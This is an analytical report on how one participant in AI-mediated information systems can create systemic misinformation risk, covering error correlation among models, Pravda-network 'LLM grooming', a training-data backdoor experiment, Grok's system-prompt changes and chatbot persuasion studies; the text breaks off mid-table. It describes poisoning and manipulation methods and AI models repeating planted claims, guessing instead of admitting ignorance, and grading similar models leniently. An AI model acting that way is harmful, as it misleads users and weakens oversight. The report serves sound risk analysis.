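# Systemic risk from a single participant in AI-mediated information systems

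## What the risk is and who can create it

An AI-mediated information system consists of the people, organisations and software agents (AI systems that take actions or send messages on their own) that get a substantial part of their information through AI models. Someone with a medical question asks a chatbot instead of opening ten web pages. A purchasing department lets an agent monitor the trade press and place orders. Because a few models answer so many of these questions, one participant can harm many others by introducing misinformation, which is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that is intended to deceive.

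A hypothetical example shows how such harm can happen. A trade blog wrongly reports that a maker of infusion pumps is running out of a valve. A widely used model draws on the post, so buyers who ask it about pumps get the answer that a shortage is coming. Some hospitals order three months early, as do the purchasing agents of several hospital chains, which ask the same model the same question. The maker's stock, adequate for ordinary demand, runs down within days, and its delivery time grows from two weeks to nine. The blog reports the longer delivery time as confirmation, other outlets repeat it, and the model can now draw on half a dozen sources for a shortage that its own answers helped to cause. Everything a buyer can check now seems to support the claim about the valve, although it is still false.

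### The participants

A participant is any one actor in the system. Five kinds matter here.

| Participant | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Publishes content that models read: a news site, a database, a blog | A claim, with or without evidence |
| Provider | Trains or serves a model on which others rely | An answer, to everyone who asks |
| Platform | Ranks and distributes content: a search engine, a social network | Reach, since its ranking settles who sees which claim |
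| Agent | Acts or sends messages on its own: a trading or shopping agent | Orders, trades and messages, which others treat as data |
| Controller of several agents | Gives many agents their instructions | One message from many senders, which can look like independent agreement |

The last rows feed into the first, because sources later report what agents do. One company can also appear in several rows. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls such combinations hybrid systems. Its examples include Bing, a search engine with built-in generative AI, and X, a social network that carries AI-generated posts.

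Nobody in the pump example lied. The blogger misread a notice, the model summarised a real page, and each agent followed its instructions. A controller with two hundred purchasing agents could start the same run on purpose by having them all report empty shelves.

### Systemic risk

Economists developed the term "systemic risk" for banks. In an often-cited 2003 definition, George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott wrote of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Steven Schwarcz's 2008 definition included the mechanism, in which an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. (Systematic risk is a different concept, the market-wide risk that an investor cannot remove by holding many different assets.) Hacker and colleagues trace this history back to the bank runs of the 1930s and conclude from it that a shock may start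 inside or outside the system, and that its effects may stay with one institution or spread to many.

In an information system, as in finance, systemic risk is the risk that the whole system stops working properly, as opposed to losses confined to one participant. A banking system works properly while payments clear and credit flows. An information system presumably works properly while its members can tell true from false well enough to act, and corrections catch up with errors. In the pump example, the corrections no longer catch up. But an information system has no balance sheet, so there is no moment when all observers would agree that it has failed. Some definitions are wider: *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, includes serious damage to social values, assets or goods, so a system could run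 smoothly and still count as a case of systemic harm. European law has its own definitions, which this report discusses later with the rules.

Hacker and colleagues derive four dimensions of systemic risk from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is scale and scope, meaning that the harm reaches a large part of the system. The second is aggregation, because some harms are collective. An institution or a social function fails, and the sum of individual losses does not capture that harm. The third is that the harm may be irreversible. The fourth is complexity, which makes the harm at least partly unpredictable because a failure spreads through interactions too complicated to describe as simple cause and effect.

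The paper applies these dimensions to hallucinations, the false statements that a model generates as if they were facts. A wrong birthday is a local problem. ChatGPT wrongly connected a Norwegian man with child murder, which is a grave harm, but under the paper's analysis even this may remain an individual harm as long as such cases are exceptional. Hallucinations become systemic when so many plausible falsehoods reach the public that trust in sources erodes, including trust in the evidence courts use, and correcting individual errors no longer restores it. Large-scale discrimination and environmental damage also qualify as systemic under the same test. All three examples qualify, and the dimensions don't specify how many falsehoods, or how much lost trust, would be enough, so they are useful as a checklist but weak at separating systemic risks from other risks.

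The same paper distinguishes four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

- Single model: hundreds of applications rest on one model or platform, so that its errors turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- Several models: different models fail together, for instance because their makers used similar data or architectures.
- Model and platform: a platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces. The paper's example is Grok, the model built into X, which produced intimate images of people without their consent on a large scale.
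- Model and institution: a police force, a bank or a public authority builds a model into its decisions. Predictive policing that carries old biases into the allocation of resources is the case in point.

One false claim can pass through several of these levels. The forecast of a pump shortage, for example, starts with a single model. It reaches a platform if a search engine displays the model's answer above its results, and an institution if a health ministry then uses the forecast to ration pumps.

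Jalli (2025), in *Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility*, puts less weight on scale and defines systemic risk by how a disturbance relates to its surroundings. The disturbance spreads through networks, meets existing weaknesses and pushes a stable system towards crisis. Jalli calls misinformation an "informational-systemic risk" because degraded information can destabilise several interdependent systems, with effects well outside the information environment. This account is compatible with that of Hacker and colleagues, who mostly describe what the damage looks like, while Jalli describes how it comes about.

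Jalli also argues that a falsehood can do damage even if few people believe it. Its circulation alone makes the truth harder to find. Belief among a few policymakers, journalists or health officials may be enough to start a cascade, and institutions that have to issue rebuttals have less capacity for other work. During Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, false rumours about identity checks at shelters discouraged vulnerable people from seeking safety and forced officials to divert resources to debunking them. Responses can also do harm. When Facebook banned the accounts of Myanmar's military, the junta retaliated by blocking the platform, which was civilians' main means of communication.

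The essay is a commentary that gathers cases from other people's studies. It does not try to work out how much of the damage came from the rumour and how much from existing weakness. On Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, it claims only that online rumours helped speed up the collapse. Still, the argument about belief matters a good deal once agents take part, because a purchasing agent's order has the same effect whether or not the agent believes in the shortage.

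### Failure, contribution and exposure

People who call a participant risky may mean its failure, its contribution, or its exposure. A participant fails when it does not do its own job, as when a model gives a false answer or an agent orders the wrong part. Its contribution is the part of the system's risk attributable to it. Roughly, this means comparing the system as it stands with the same system without the participant's errors. A later section gives the formulas. Its exposure is how much it is harmed when the system or another participant fails.

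A participant's contribution to the risk can differ greatly from its exposure to it. A small clinic that buys its pumps by telephone and has never consulted a model has not failed at anything and contributes almost nothing to the shortage, but it still waits nine weeks. The provider of the model contributes a lot to the shortage but has little exposure to it, since it buys no pumps.

A popular model that rarely errs can still give out more false answers than a less accurate rival with few users. Suppose the popular model answers 500 million questions a day and errs once in 10,000 answers, while the rival answers 100,000 and errs once in 100. The rival's error rate is a hundred times as high, but the popular model gives 50,000 false answers a day and the rival gives 1,000. The popular model's contribution to systemic risk also depends on how many of its errors are the same. Errors on unrelated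 matters are mostly individual misfortunes, but if a large share of the 50,000 are the same false statement about pumps, given to every buyer in the same week, the buyers all act on it at once and the stock runs out.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a reason to expect such popular models. Leading models cost so much that only well-resourced organisations can build them, so many agents may rely on a few models, which become critical nodes in the network. The report also notes that newer developers such as DeepSeek have built strong models more cheaply, so this concentration could weaken.

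An obscure agent can matter just as much if it sits in a central position. For example, a small service might read stock figures off suppliers' websites and pass them to the purchasing agents of forty hospital chains. Few buyers have heard of it and it rarely makes mistakes, but if it misreads a figure, all forty chains receive the error. Hammond and colleagues cite a precedent from power grids, where the lines most likely to cause a collapse are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. AI systems may come to deal with other AI systems because these respond faster, cost less and are always available, and some of them could end up more central than anyone intended.

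The influence of someone who controls several agents depends on how many they control. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which agents derived from one language model played a naming game. Once the agents using a minority name reached a critical share, the whole population adopted it. The result shows that a large enough minority can change a convention. But names in such a game are neither true nor false, so the result does not show whether a false claim would spread as easily among agents that can check it.

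In other systems, every participant errs slightly and no one is to blame. Hammond and colleagues approximated this in a small experiment. They used GPT-4 to write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in varying styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the same questions from the new text after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

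If the loss is spread evenly, each rewrite removes about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor comparing one version with the last could easily miss. On that assumption, leaving out any one of the eight rewriters would raise the score only to about 64%. Together, though, the eight rewrites remove more than a third of the facts. These figures call for some caution because both models are several generations old, humorous rewrites encourage omissions, and omitted facts lower the score just as invented ones do.

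### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Testing each of these participants separately will miss most of the danger. Hammond and colleagues point out that a system can function as intended locally and still contribute to significant harm globally. They found that developers test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon interact. Their report sorts the resulting failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should not, as in markets). The run on the pumps is a conflict in this sense, because all the hospitals would do better if none of them ordered early, but each does so to protect itself. False information starts the conflict, which then spreads from buyer to buyer through what the report calls network effects.

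Better alignment, meaning agents that act faithfully on the wishes of the people they serve, does not remove the problem, because the agents in the example already act this way. Hammond and colleagues go further and argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous outcomes together.

Darius and colleagues list this risk as a lack of system-level safety. They cite experiments by Erisken and colleagues in which no linear combination of the results from single language models predicted how a group of them behaved. They also adopt an observation from John Rushby, who writes on the composition of safe systems, that safe components can produce unsafe behaviour through an unanticipated interaction or through unanticipated behaviour along a known connection. The pump example could involve both. Perhaps nobody foresaw that the agents would react to stock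 figures which their own orders were moving. Everybody knew that the model summarised web pages, and in doing so it passed on a blogger's mistake as fact.

The study's second scenario, about welfare offices, has the same loop as the pump scenario. It starts from SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods, and imagines many agents exchanging such assessments in the future. An early, mistaken "high-risk" label passes from one agency to the next. Officials watch the labelled people more closely and so find more infractions, which seem to justify the label. Some people stop applying for benefits out of distrust, which looks like falling need in the data. Each agent may act rationally for itself and still reinforce the pattern it is adapting to, much as a hospital has good reason to order early once the others have done so. SyRI and the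 comparable systems in Australia and Italy that the study draws on were real, but the network of agents is the study's own extrapolation. The scenario therefore shows that such a loop is conceivable but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

### Whether one participant can pose a systemic risk

One might object that a risk is either systemic or individual, but not both. Kaufman and Scott's definition seems to support this, since it contrasts the breakdown of a system with the breakdown of its parts. On this view, a problem caused by one model calls for repairing that model, while if the problem lies in how the participants are connected, there is little point in singling out one of them.

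But the definition only requires that the system fail, and the failure can start anywhere. Schwarcz's version even requires an event that starts the chain. A single participant can therefore cause a systemic failure, as when one bank's collapse brings about the collapse of others. Hacker and colleagues likewise describe systemic risk as both individual and collective, because when it materialises it severely harms members of the system and also destabilises the system itself. Repairing the participant does not always repair the system. Even if the provider corrects its model's answer within an hour, the pump maker's warehouse will still be empty.

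The objection still has some force. No single participant is the cause in the chain of rewrites. And a participant's contribution to risk, unlike its rate of error, always depends on the rest of the system too. The trade blog was just as careless before any model read it, but its contribution grew when a provider changed which pages its model searches. The blogger may never have heard of the change.

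## How false information enters a model's answers

In the pump example, a model picked up a blogger's mistake. A model can also make its own mistakes, even when every page it reads is correct, and a provider can introduce falsehoods by changing the model's instructions. How a falsehood enters partly determines how many people receive it. An error about one topic reaches only the people who ask about that topic, while a change to the instructions can affect every conversation at once.

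### How many people ask chatbots about the news

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI, though most of their questions have nothing to do with news. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the 2026 edition of the Reuters Institute's annual survey found that 10% of respondents worldwide use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% among 18- to 24-year-olds. Only 1% of all respondents call chatbots their main source of news.

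British figures look higher. *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news*, a summary by the media regulator Ofcom, reports that 21% of adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month, and 13% had used ChatGPT. The sample was large, at 5,397 adults according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, but asking about the past month always includes more occasional users than asking about weekly use.

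Many of these users probably never see the original report. In the Reuters Institute survey, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to its sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% figure counts people who never use chatbots, so the share among actual users must be higher. A third said they use chatbots to check whether a news source is reliable. If the model has the story wrong, its judgment of the source can be wrong too.

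### The model's own errors

The provider is responsible for these errors, since it trains the model and decides whether the model should answer questions it has little information about. The most extensive evidence on news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a point of view that the source does not contain) and context. On each criterion, they rated an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

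| Assistant | At least one significant issue | Significant issue with sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

An answer could be correct and still count toward the 45% because its link led to an irrelevant page, so the figure is not the share of false answers, though it is often quoted as if it were. On accuracy, the criterion closest to misinformation, 20% of answers had significant issues, and the four assistants ranged only from 18% to 22%. Perplexity gave much better links than Gemini but made about as many factual errors.

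Many of the errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Other errors were made up. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving events, when many people are likely to be asking the same question.

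Two features of the design may have raised the rates. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would ask for this, and it gave the assistants another way to fail on sourcing. The journalists also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were summarising, and those organisations have a commercial and political interest in the result.

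Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, and the share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. The first round tested paid versions of some assistants and the second only free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Providers have replaced the tested models since the study, so it is better evidence for the kinds of error than for today's rates.

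AI assistants now decline fewer questions because of a choice their providers make. A model that answers everything will also answer questions for which the web offers only bad material. In the EBU and BBC study, assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the first BBC round. The study also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, which found that chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained live web search. OpenAI researchers quoted in the study blame training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

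### Planted material and gaps in coverage

False information can enter a model's answers through training data or web search. Providers use crawlers to collect web pages for training, and anything false in those pages can stay in the model until the provider retrains it. Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so a false page can affect answers from the time a search engine lists it until the provider excludes it.

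The best-known attempt to exploit both ways is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counted 150 sites and cited an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, inferred from the huge output and tiny readership that the operators publish for web crawlers. The American Sunlight Project calls this "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

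Whoever runs the Pravda network controls many sources at once, and the network's material also spreads through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to Pravda domains in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes, the comments users attach to misleading posts. A provider that blocked every Pravda domain could still pick up the network's claims from Wikipedia.

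Several groups have measured how often chatbots repeat such claims. NewsGuard ran its first audit of the network in early 2025 and another in January 2026, which Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* describes. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the first audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, and reached a much lower figure. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* gives the results of a test by the British think tank Demos, which used claims from a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded this supposed human rights organisation, which is under EU and US sanctions. The most recent audit, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), covers only topics that mainstream media have neglected.

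| Audit | Test | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 false claims, three styles of prompt, ten chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, four chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026, in Pplware | Five false claims | Repeating the claim as true | 50% |
| Demos, 2026, in Lasi.lv | 50 claims, five models, three languages | Using the material in a way that could spread it | 16.6% |
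| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage, two models | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |

The rates range from 5% to 71% because the audits asked different questions and counted different answers as failures. In its first audit, NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as an innocent question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the model's safeguards. NewsGuard used each style for 150 of the 450 prompts but did not publish separate rates, so the 33% does not show how often chatbots get an ordinary question wrong. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Neutral questions also drew false answers in NewsGuard's audit. When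 asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots confirmed that they had.

NewsGuard's rule on caveats explains less of the gap than one might expect. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that, of 570 answers in an earlier NewsGuard audit, 152 repeated the false claim and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Including those 29 raises the rate from 27% to 32%. The definition of failure matters far more in Demos's results. Besides the 16.6% counted as failures, another 30.9% of answers dealt with the topic without mentioning that the information came from a sanctioned organisation. Counting those as failures too raises the rate to almost 48%.

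The first two audits are much closer on how often answers link to the network. NewsGuard found links to its false stories in 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, and Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 of 416, or 8%. Only four of those 34 answers used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, although about ten presented Pravda as one side among conflicting reports.

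Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so that a search returns whatever else exists. Their broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, never produced a Pravda link. Nearly all the links came from narrow questions, such as one about an alleged Pentagon programme of 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. This counts against the explanation Chine Labbé of NewsGuard gives in the Pplware article. She says chatbots favour whatever is most widespread, so the network succeeds by publishing in volume. But the network also publishes plenty about NATO in Ukraine, where it competes with well-known newspapers. GDI's high rate also supports the data void explanation, since its researchers deliberately looked for gaps in coverage.

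The data-void explanation, however, does not show where most of the false answers came from. Only 21 answers in the study confirmed a false claim, and about 14 of them came from Gemini, which never cited Pravda. Missing coverage may explain why Copilot, the source of most of the links, cited the network. Gemini's false answers could have come from other pages, training data or invention, which cannot be ruled out according to the paper. With only 13 questions, one or two different topics could also have changed the rate noticeably.

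Grooming and data voids are also hard to separate. Every invented event starts as a data void, because no newspaper covers it until someone debunks it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids artificially, but doubt that the Pravda network does so, since it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk and doesn't focus on obscure topics. However, the network has 370 sites and publishes about six million articles a year, according to Pplware's figures for 2025. At that volume, it will fill many voids without targeting them.

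Gaps in coverage are larger in smaller languages. Journalists at France 24 asked Copilot about a false rumour that a Dane had died in an attack on a flight school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot rejected the rumour in English and French but confirmed it in Danish, Finnish and Slovene. Such planted claims reach few people, because someone has to ask a specific question about a poorly covered topic, perhaps in the right language. When journalists at the German broadcaster NDR tried 30 queries, only two answers cited the network, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. In a niche market such as infusion pumps, though, the few people who ask may include most of the buyers.

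Training data is harder to audit, because a claim the model has learned comes with no link to its source. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that they had trained models of different sizes on data that included a small number of tampered documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 were enough for every size tested, even though the larger models learned from far more clean data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to tamper with.

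The experiment used a meaningless trigger phrase. It did not test whether 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model, which is how Centrum.cz describes the result. A meaningless phrase has no competition in the rest of the data, whereas a false claim about a well-known subject competes with thousands of accurate pages. An obscure subject might have no accurate pages, so the result gives some reason to worry about data voids in training as well, but it does not measure false beliefs.

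The provider shares responsibility for planted material with whoever planted it, since it decides which sites its model may use and how the model presents them. Some of these decisions should be easy, yet Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported in September that chatbots were still passing on material from outlets on a public sanctions list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists surveyed on 24 AI risks assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They ranked false information among the five most severe risks.

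Providers dispute some of the test results. OpenAI told Demos that the model in the study, GPT-4.1 Mini, was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. This objection is fair for ChatGPT's users, but businesses build their own services on developer models, and their customers may have no way of knowing which model is answering.

### Changes made by the provider

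A provider can alter all of a model's answers at once by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The clearest cases involve Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Grok's first widely reported failure was an ordinary error that the provider was slow to correct. After Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential election in July 2024, Grok falsely told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states, which would have kept Kamala Harris off the ballot there. Only paying subscribers could use Grok then, but screenshots of the answer spread well beyond that group. Grok kept giving the answer for more than a week. Five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in their states, wrote to Musk in protest, and X then began directing users with election questions to an official voting website. The provider also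 made this change, and it took effect for all users at once.

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It promised to publish its system prompts, require a review before any employee could change them, and have a team monitor answers around the clock.

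These measures did not prevent Grok from posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler two months later. xAI traced the posts to an update that had been active for 16 hours.

Many people who had never asked Grok anything saw the May replies, because its answers on X are public posts. But the intrusion was so crude that users noticed it within hours. The February instruction was probably more dangerous in this respect, because it affected only answers on certain subjects, and those answers would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know what the model had left out. Users found it because they could get Grok to display its instructions. If a provider kept its prompts secret, outsiders would have to infer such a change from the answers, and they would struggle to tell a deliberate omission from an ordinary error.

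### Whether false answers change beliefs

People who receive a false answer do not necessarily believe it. Sceptics such as Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay on AI and elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that attention limits the effect of misinformation more than supply does. People see a tiny part of what is online, mostly from sources they already know, and heavy consumers of misinformation tend to be a small group who seek it out. More false content therefore reaches few new readers, and those readers usually have political loyalties that a single message hardly shifts.

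Alyukov and colleagues argue that a planted claim appears in a chatbot's answer only when a user asks a very specific question on a poorly covered topic and the model's safeguards also fail. They also warn that alarm about disinformation can itself reduce trust in reliable media. The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, which gives some support to doubts about the threat. But the figure is 44% among people who use chatbots for news, and these are the people who receive the false answers.

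The argument about demand fits social media, where people can scroll past false posts they don't want, better than it fits chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants information but can receive misinformation with it, and may not know that the answer comes from a site they would never have visited.

Recent experiments also weaken the claim that persuasion barely works. In a 2025 study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models measurably shifted opinions, and conversations had a larger effect than written messages of the same kind. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

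In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues reported similar results from real election campaigns. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around ten points. These are large effects for political persuasion, though most voters remained far from changing sides.

In a 2026 preprint, Thomas Costello and colleagues tested a model's effect on false beliefs more directly. About 2,700 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the model to argue either for or against the theory. Arguing for it raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, and the model's normal safeguards made little difference. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect. Telling the model to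 use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory.

In all three experiments, the researchers recruited participants, kept them in conversation and told the model to persuade them. Simon and Altay can reasonably reply that few people spend ten minutes with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, and that an experiment cannot show how often such conversations occur. The results therefore apply most to a provider or controller who sets out to persuade, and less to a model that gets a fact wrong in passing.

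Political opinions are also unusually hard to change. Most of the evidence on both sides concerns elections, war and conspiracy theories, subjects on which people already have views. A hospital buyer who asks how long a pump will take to arrive isn't attached to any particular answer, and will probably order based on the one given unless the supplier's own figure is at hand.

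## How reliance on the same models turns one error into many

When an AI model gives a hospital the wrong delivery time for an infusion pump, the error affects only that hospital if other buyers get different answers. Some models will overstate the time and others will understate it, so some hospitals order early, others order late, and the maker's stock lasts. If the models share an error, it shifts the hospitals' orders in the same direction and does not cancel out. How much the error affects the market depends on how many models the buyers use, how many buyers use each one, and how similar the models' errors are.

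### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose N models each estimate the delivery time. Each is right on average, and its error has variance σ², the average squared error. The error correlation ρ measures how much two models tend to err in the same direction at the same time. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors are always identical.

To find the variance of the average error, add up the N errors, square the sum and divide by N². Squaring produces N squares, which average σ² each, and N(N − 1) products of two different models' errors, which average ρσ² each. This gives

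variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of models N grows, the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks but ρσ² stays the same. With σ² = 1 and independent errors, ten models reduce the variance to 0.1 and a hundred reduce it to 0.01. With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 1 for one model, 0.55 for ten and 0.505 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.5.

When the errors of N models have correlation ρ, averaging the models is equivalent to averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than two. The formula assumes that the models are right on average. If they share a consistent bias, averaging does not remove it.

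### Providers of unequal size

Users are not spread evenly across models. Suppose four providers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of users, all users of one provider receive the same error, and the four errors are independent, each with variance σ². (The shares are invented, and the arithmetic does not come from a published study.) Each provider's error counts in proportion to its share of users, so the variance of the average error is σ² times the sum of the squared shares, or 0.30σ². The largest provider, with 40% of users, contributes 0.16σ², or 53% of the variance.

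If rivals' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, each pair of providers adds a joint term to the variance. When that term is split equally between the two, a provider with share s contributes s² + ρs(1 − s) to the variance.

| Share of users | Part of the variance, independent errors | Part of the variance, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 (53%) | 0.28 (43%) |
| 30% | 0.09 (30%) | 0.195 (30%) |
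| 20% | 0.04 (13%) | 0.12 (18%) |
| 10% | 0.01 (3%) | 0.055 (8%) |
| All users | 0.30 | 0.65 |

When errors are independent, a provider's contribution to the variance grows faster than its number of users. The largest provider has four times as many users as the smallest but contributes sixteen times as much variance. That ratio falls to about five when the correlation between providers' errors is ρ = 0.5, and it would be exactly four at ρ = 1. As ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the largest provider's contribution increases from 0.16 to 0.28, but its percentage of the total falls because the other providers' combined contribution grows faster.

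Breaking up a dominant provider also achieves less when providers' errors are correlated. Dividing the market equally among four providers would lower the variance from 0.30 to 0.25 (17%) if their errors were independent, but only from 0.65 to 0.625 (4%) if the correlation were ρ = 0.5.

### How far models err alike

When two models get the same question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions,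 most of them with ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

On the Hugging Face questions, when two models were both wrong, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they chose the same wrong option by about seven percentage points, and sharing a basic network design raised it by about eight. Some similarities had no visible explanation. A Google model and one from Writer, a company with no publicly stated connection to the Google model, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both missed. A buyer who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing.

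Two accurate models often agree because both are often right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that removes this effect. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest excess possible. A score of zero means the two models agree no more than independent models would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option as well as its final choice. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two benchmarks, comparing each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that errors grow more alike as models improve, even across developers. Harder questions raised the similarity only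 slightly, so difficulty explains little of it.

Both studies probably overstate how unusual the agreement is, because their baselines assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how attractive a question's wrong options are. If one wrong option reflects a common misconception, unrelated models will tend to choose it too. This helps explain the agreement, but the pump maker's warehouse empties whatever the reason for the shared mistake.

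A model used to check another can miss the errors they share. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy.

The agreement rates in these studies are not values of ρ, so they cannot be used in the variance formula. Three newer papers measured error correlations directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier models (the most capable available) judged which of two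 answers was better.

| Paper | Task | Models | Average error correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
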